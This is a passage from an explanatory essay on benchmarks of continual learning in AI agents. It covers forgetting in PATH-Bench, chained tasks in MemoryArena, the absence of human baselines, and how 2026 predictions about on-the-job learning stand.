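A model that improves in week one may have lost the improvement by week ten. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by testing a model on the same task first without preparation, then after five tasks expected to help, and then repeatedly during a run of about 100 others. Only the other tasks add to the model's memory. To decide which tasks help which, the researchers gave three models one task as an example and checked whether they then did better or worse on another.

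On programming tasks, a memory system called HippoRAG-v2 kept an average improvement of 7.0 points over its cold start after a history made up mostly of unhelpful tasks. The paper's other measures imply that the five helpful tasks had raised its score by about 17 points, so it later lost more than half of that gain. Another system, AutoSkill, gained only about 7 points but kept nearly all of them. Testing both systems only at the beginning and the end would have shown about the same improvement.

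Even when most of the task history was helpful, five of the eight systems gradually fell below the scores they had reached after the warm-up. Recent tasks affected them more than older ones, so a short run of unhelpful tasks could undo the gains from a longer helpful run, and later helpful tasks could partly restore them. In a preliminary experiment, changing the order of the same 50 tasks moved one system from first place to fourth, so a study that uses only one order may rank the wrong system first. Yang and colleagues reduced forgetting in all the cases they tried by having a filter discard unsuitable lessons before each task. All their systems ran on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models may behave differently.

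Later work often depends on earlier work, so a forgotten detail does more harm. In a shopping task from *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model buys a set of products over six sessions, and each product has to fit the earlier ones, as a lens has to fit a camera. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the individual purchases right but only 12% of the complete sets. If every purchase had an equal and independent 79% chance, about 24% of the sets would have been right, so the result fits the paper's finding that success falls as the chain of sessions gets longer. No system planned a whole group trip in which later travellers' wishes depended on earlier ones' bookings. The systems tested were mostly small or older models. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel task in August, also with a small or older model, which got at most 4% of the partial credit with any type of memory.

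People helped prepare some of these five benchmarks, but none has scores from people. Two or three experts reviewed each task in *Continual Learning Bench* and judged that a system could learn it. Mathematicians and physicists spent 8 to 10 hours on each reasoning task in *MemoryArena*. *SWE-Bench-CL* uses estimates of how long a person would need for each fix. It also says that an engineer who has fixed 100 bugs in a project will be better at the next one than a newcomer, which is surely true, but it did not measure this. *AgentStream* and *PATH-Bench* compare systems only with each other. A gain of 25.4% could therefore be far below what a person would achieve on the same tasks, or above it. Among the tests of learning by trial and error described so far, only Learn2Play Bench and ARC-AGI-3 have scores from people, and their games last hours at most.

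Two other tests come closer to office work. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) simulated a trainee's first day and found that agents did significantly worse without human guidance than with it. This gives some idea of how much guidance helps, but one day is too short to show whether agents come to need less of it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 sequences of five linked assignments, written by more than 50 industry experts for 89 professional roles. Paying newcomers to work through the same assignments could provide a good basis for the missing comparison, though five assignments are closer to a first fortnight than to six months.

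A comparison should also record whether the learning took place in context, in stored memory or in the weights. A commenter on *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, who worked on a recent paper on evaluation, calls these the three levels of continual learning. At the end of the year, the researcher could start a new session, then remove the model's notes, then restore its original weights, and test it after each step. Each drop in the score would show how much the model had kept at that level. None of the results from the five benchmarks involves changing the weights, which is the most ambitious approach.

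### What would count as evidence

The observations worth looking for differ between a job, a niche skill and a single problem.

| | The gap is closing | The gap is not closing |
|---|---|---|
| A particular job | After six months a model does much better than a copy without its experience, and the owner spends less time on it every month | Scores rise only with new releases, and the owner is still correcting mistakes from the first month |
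| A niche skill | A model needs about as many examples as a person, and fewer still in the next laboratory | Every laboratory has to supply its own large training set |
| One hard problem | Models solve more problems from a list fixed in advance, for the same money, including problems with no automatic checker | Successes increase only when developers pay for more attempts, or only where a program can check the answer |

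For a job, the relevant measure is how much the model improves compared with a person over the same months. A rising score on first-attempt tests doesn't measure either one's improvement, though it might well persuade a firm to buy the model.

For the niche skill, a researcher could give a model 30 labelled slides, then 100, 300 and so on until it matched the biologist. If she had needed 200 slides and the model needed 20,000, the ratio would be 100. If that ratio fell to 10 over the next two releases, it would be strong evidence that the gap was closing, even if the model still always did worse than the biologist when both had the same number of slides. The slides have to come from a laboratory whose methods are not in the model's training data.

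With single problems, a sign of learning is that solving one makes the next take less work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies this idea to machine-learning research. It gives an agent a series of projects with fixed budgets and measures how earlier projects affect where the agent starts on later ones, what it explores and how good its final results are.

### How the predictions stand in December 2026

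Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date or standard for judging this, so the remark is hard to prove wrong. Later developments partly support it. Skill files and better context handling have produced large improvements without any new way of changing a model's weights, but models still often fail to apply lessons to new cases.

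Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026 is easier to check, though the answer depends on what counts as solving continual learning "in a satisfying way". Bing Liu, the textbook author, set a strict standard when he told Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old. No general-purpose model on the market appears to do all that, so by Liu's standard the prediction is failing with a few weeks of the year left. Someone satisfied by a model that keeps useful notes could say it has come true. The benchmark results cast some doubt on that claim too, though nearly all of them come from models released in the spring or earlier.

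Patel bet at even odds that AI would be able to handle a small firm's taxes by 2028 and any white-collar job by 2032. Both bets are still open. Even odds leave a 50% chance that it takes longer, so missing either date would not by itself show that he had judged badly. By June 2026 he was calling on-the-job learning the next big breakthrough, and he thought computer use might soon be solved.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made a bolder claim, though he gave no date. He wrote that developers need only "keep scaling systems" to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The researcher could test that fairly directly with the forty firms. After a year, she would give the accountant each firm's monthly record of mistakes, with the names removed, and ask which firms had hired a person.
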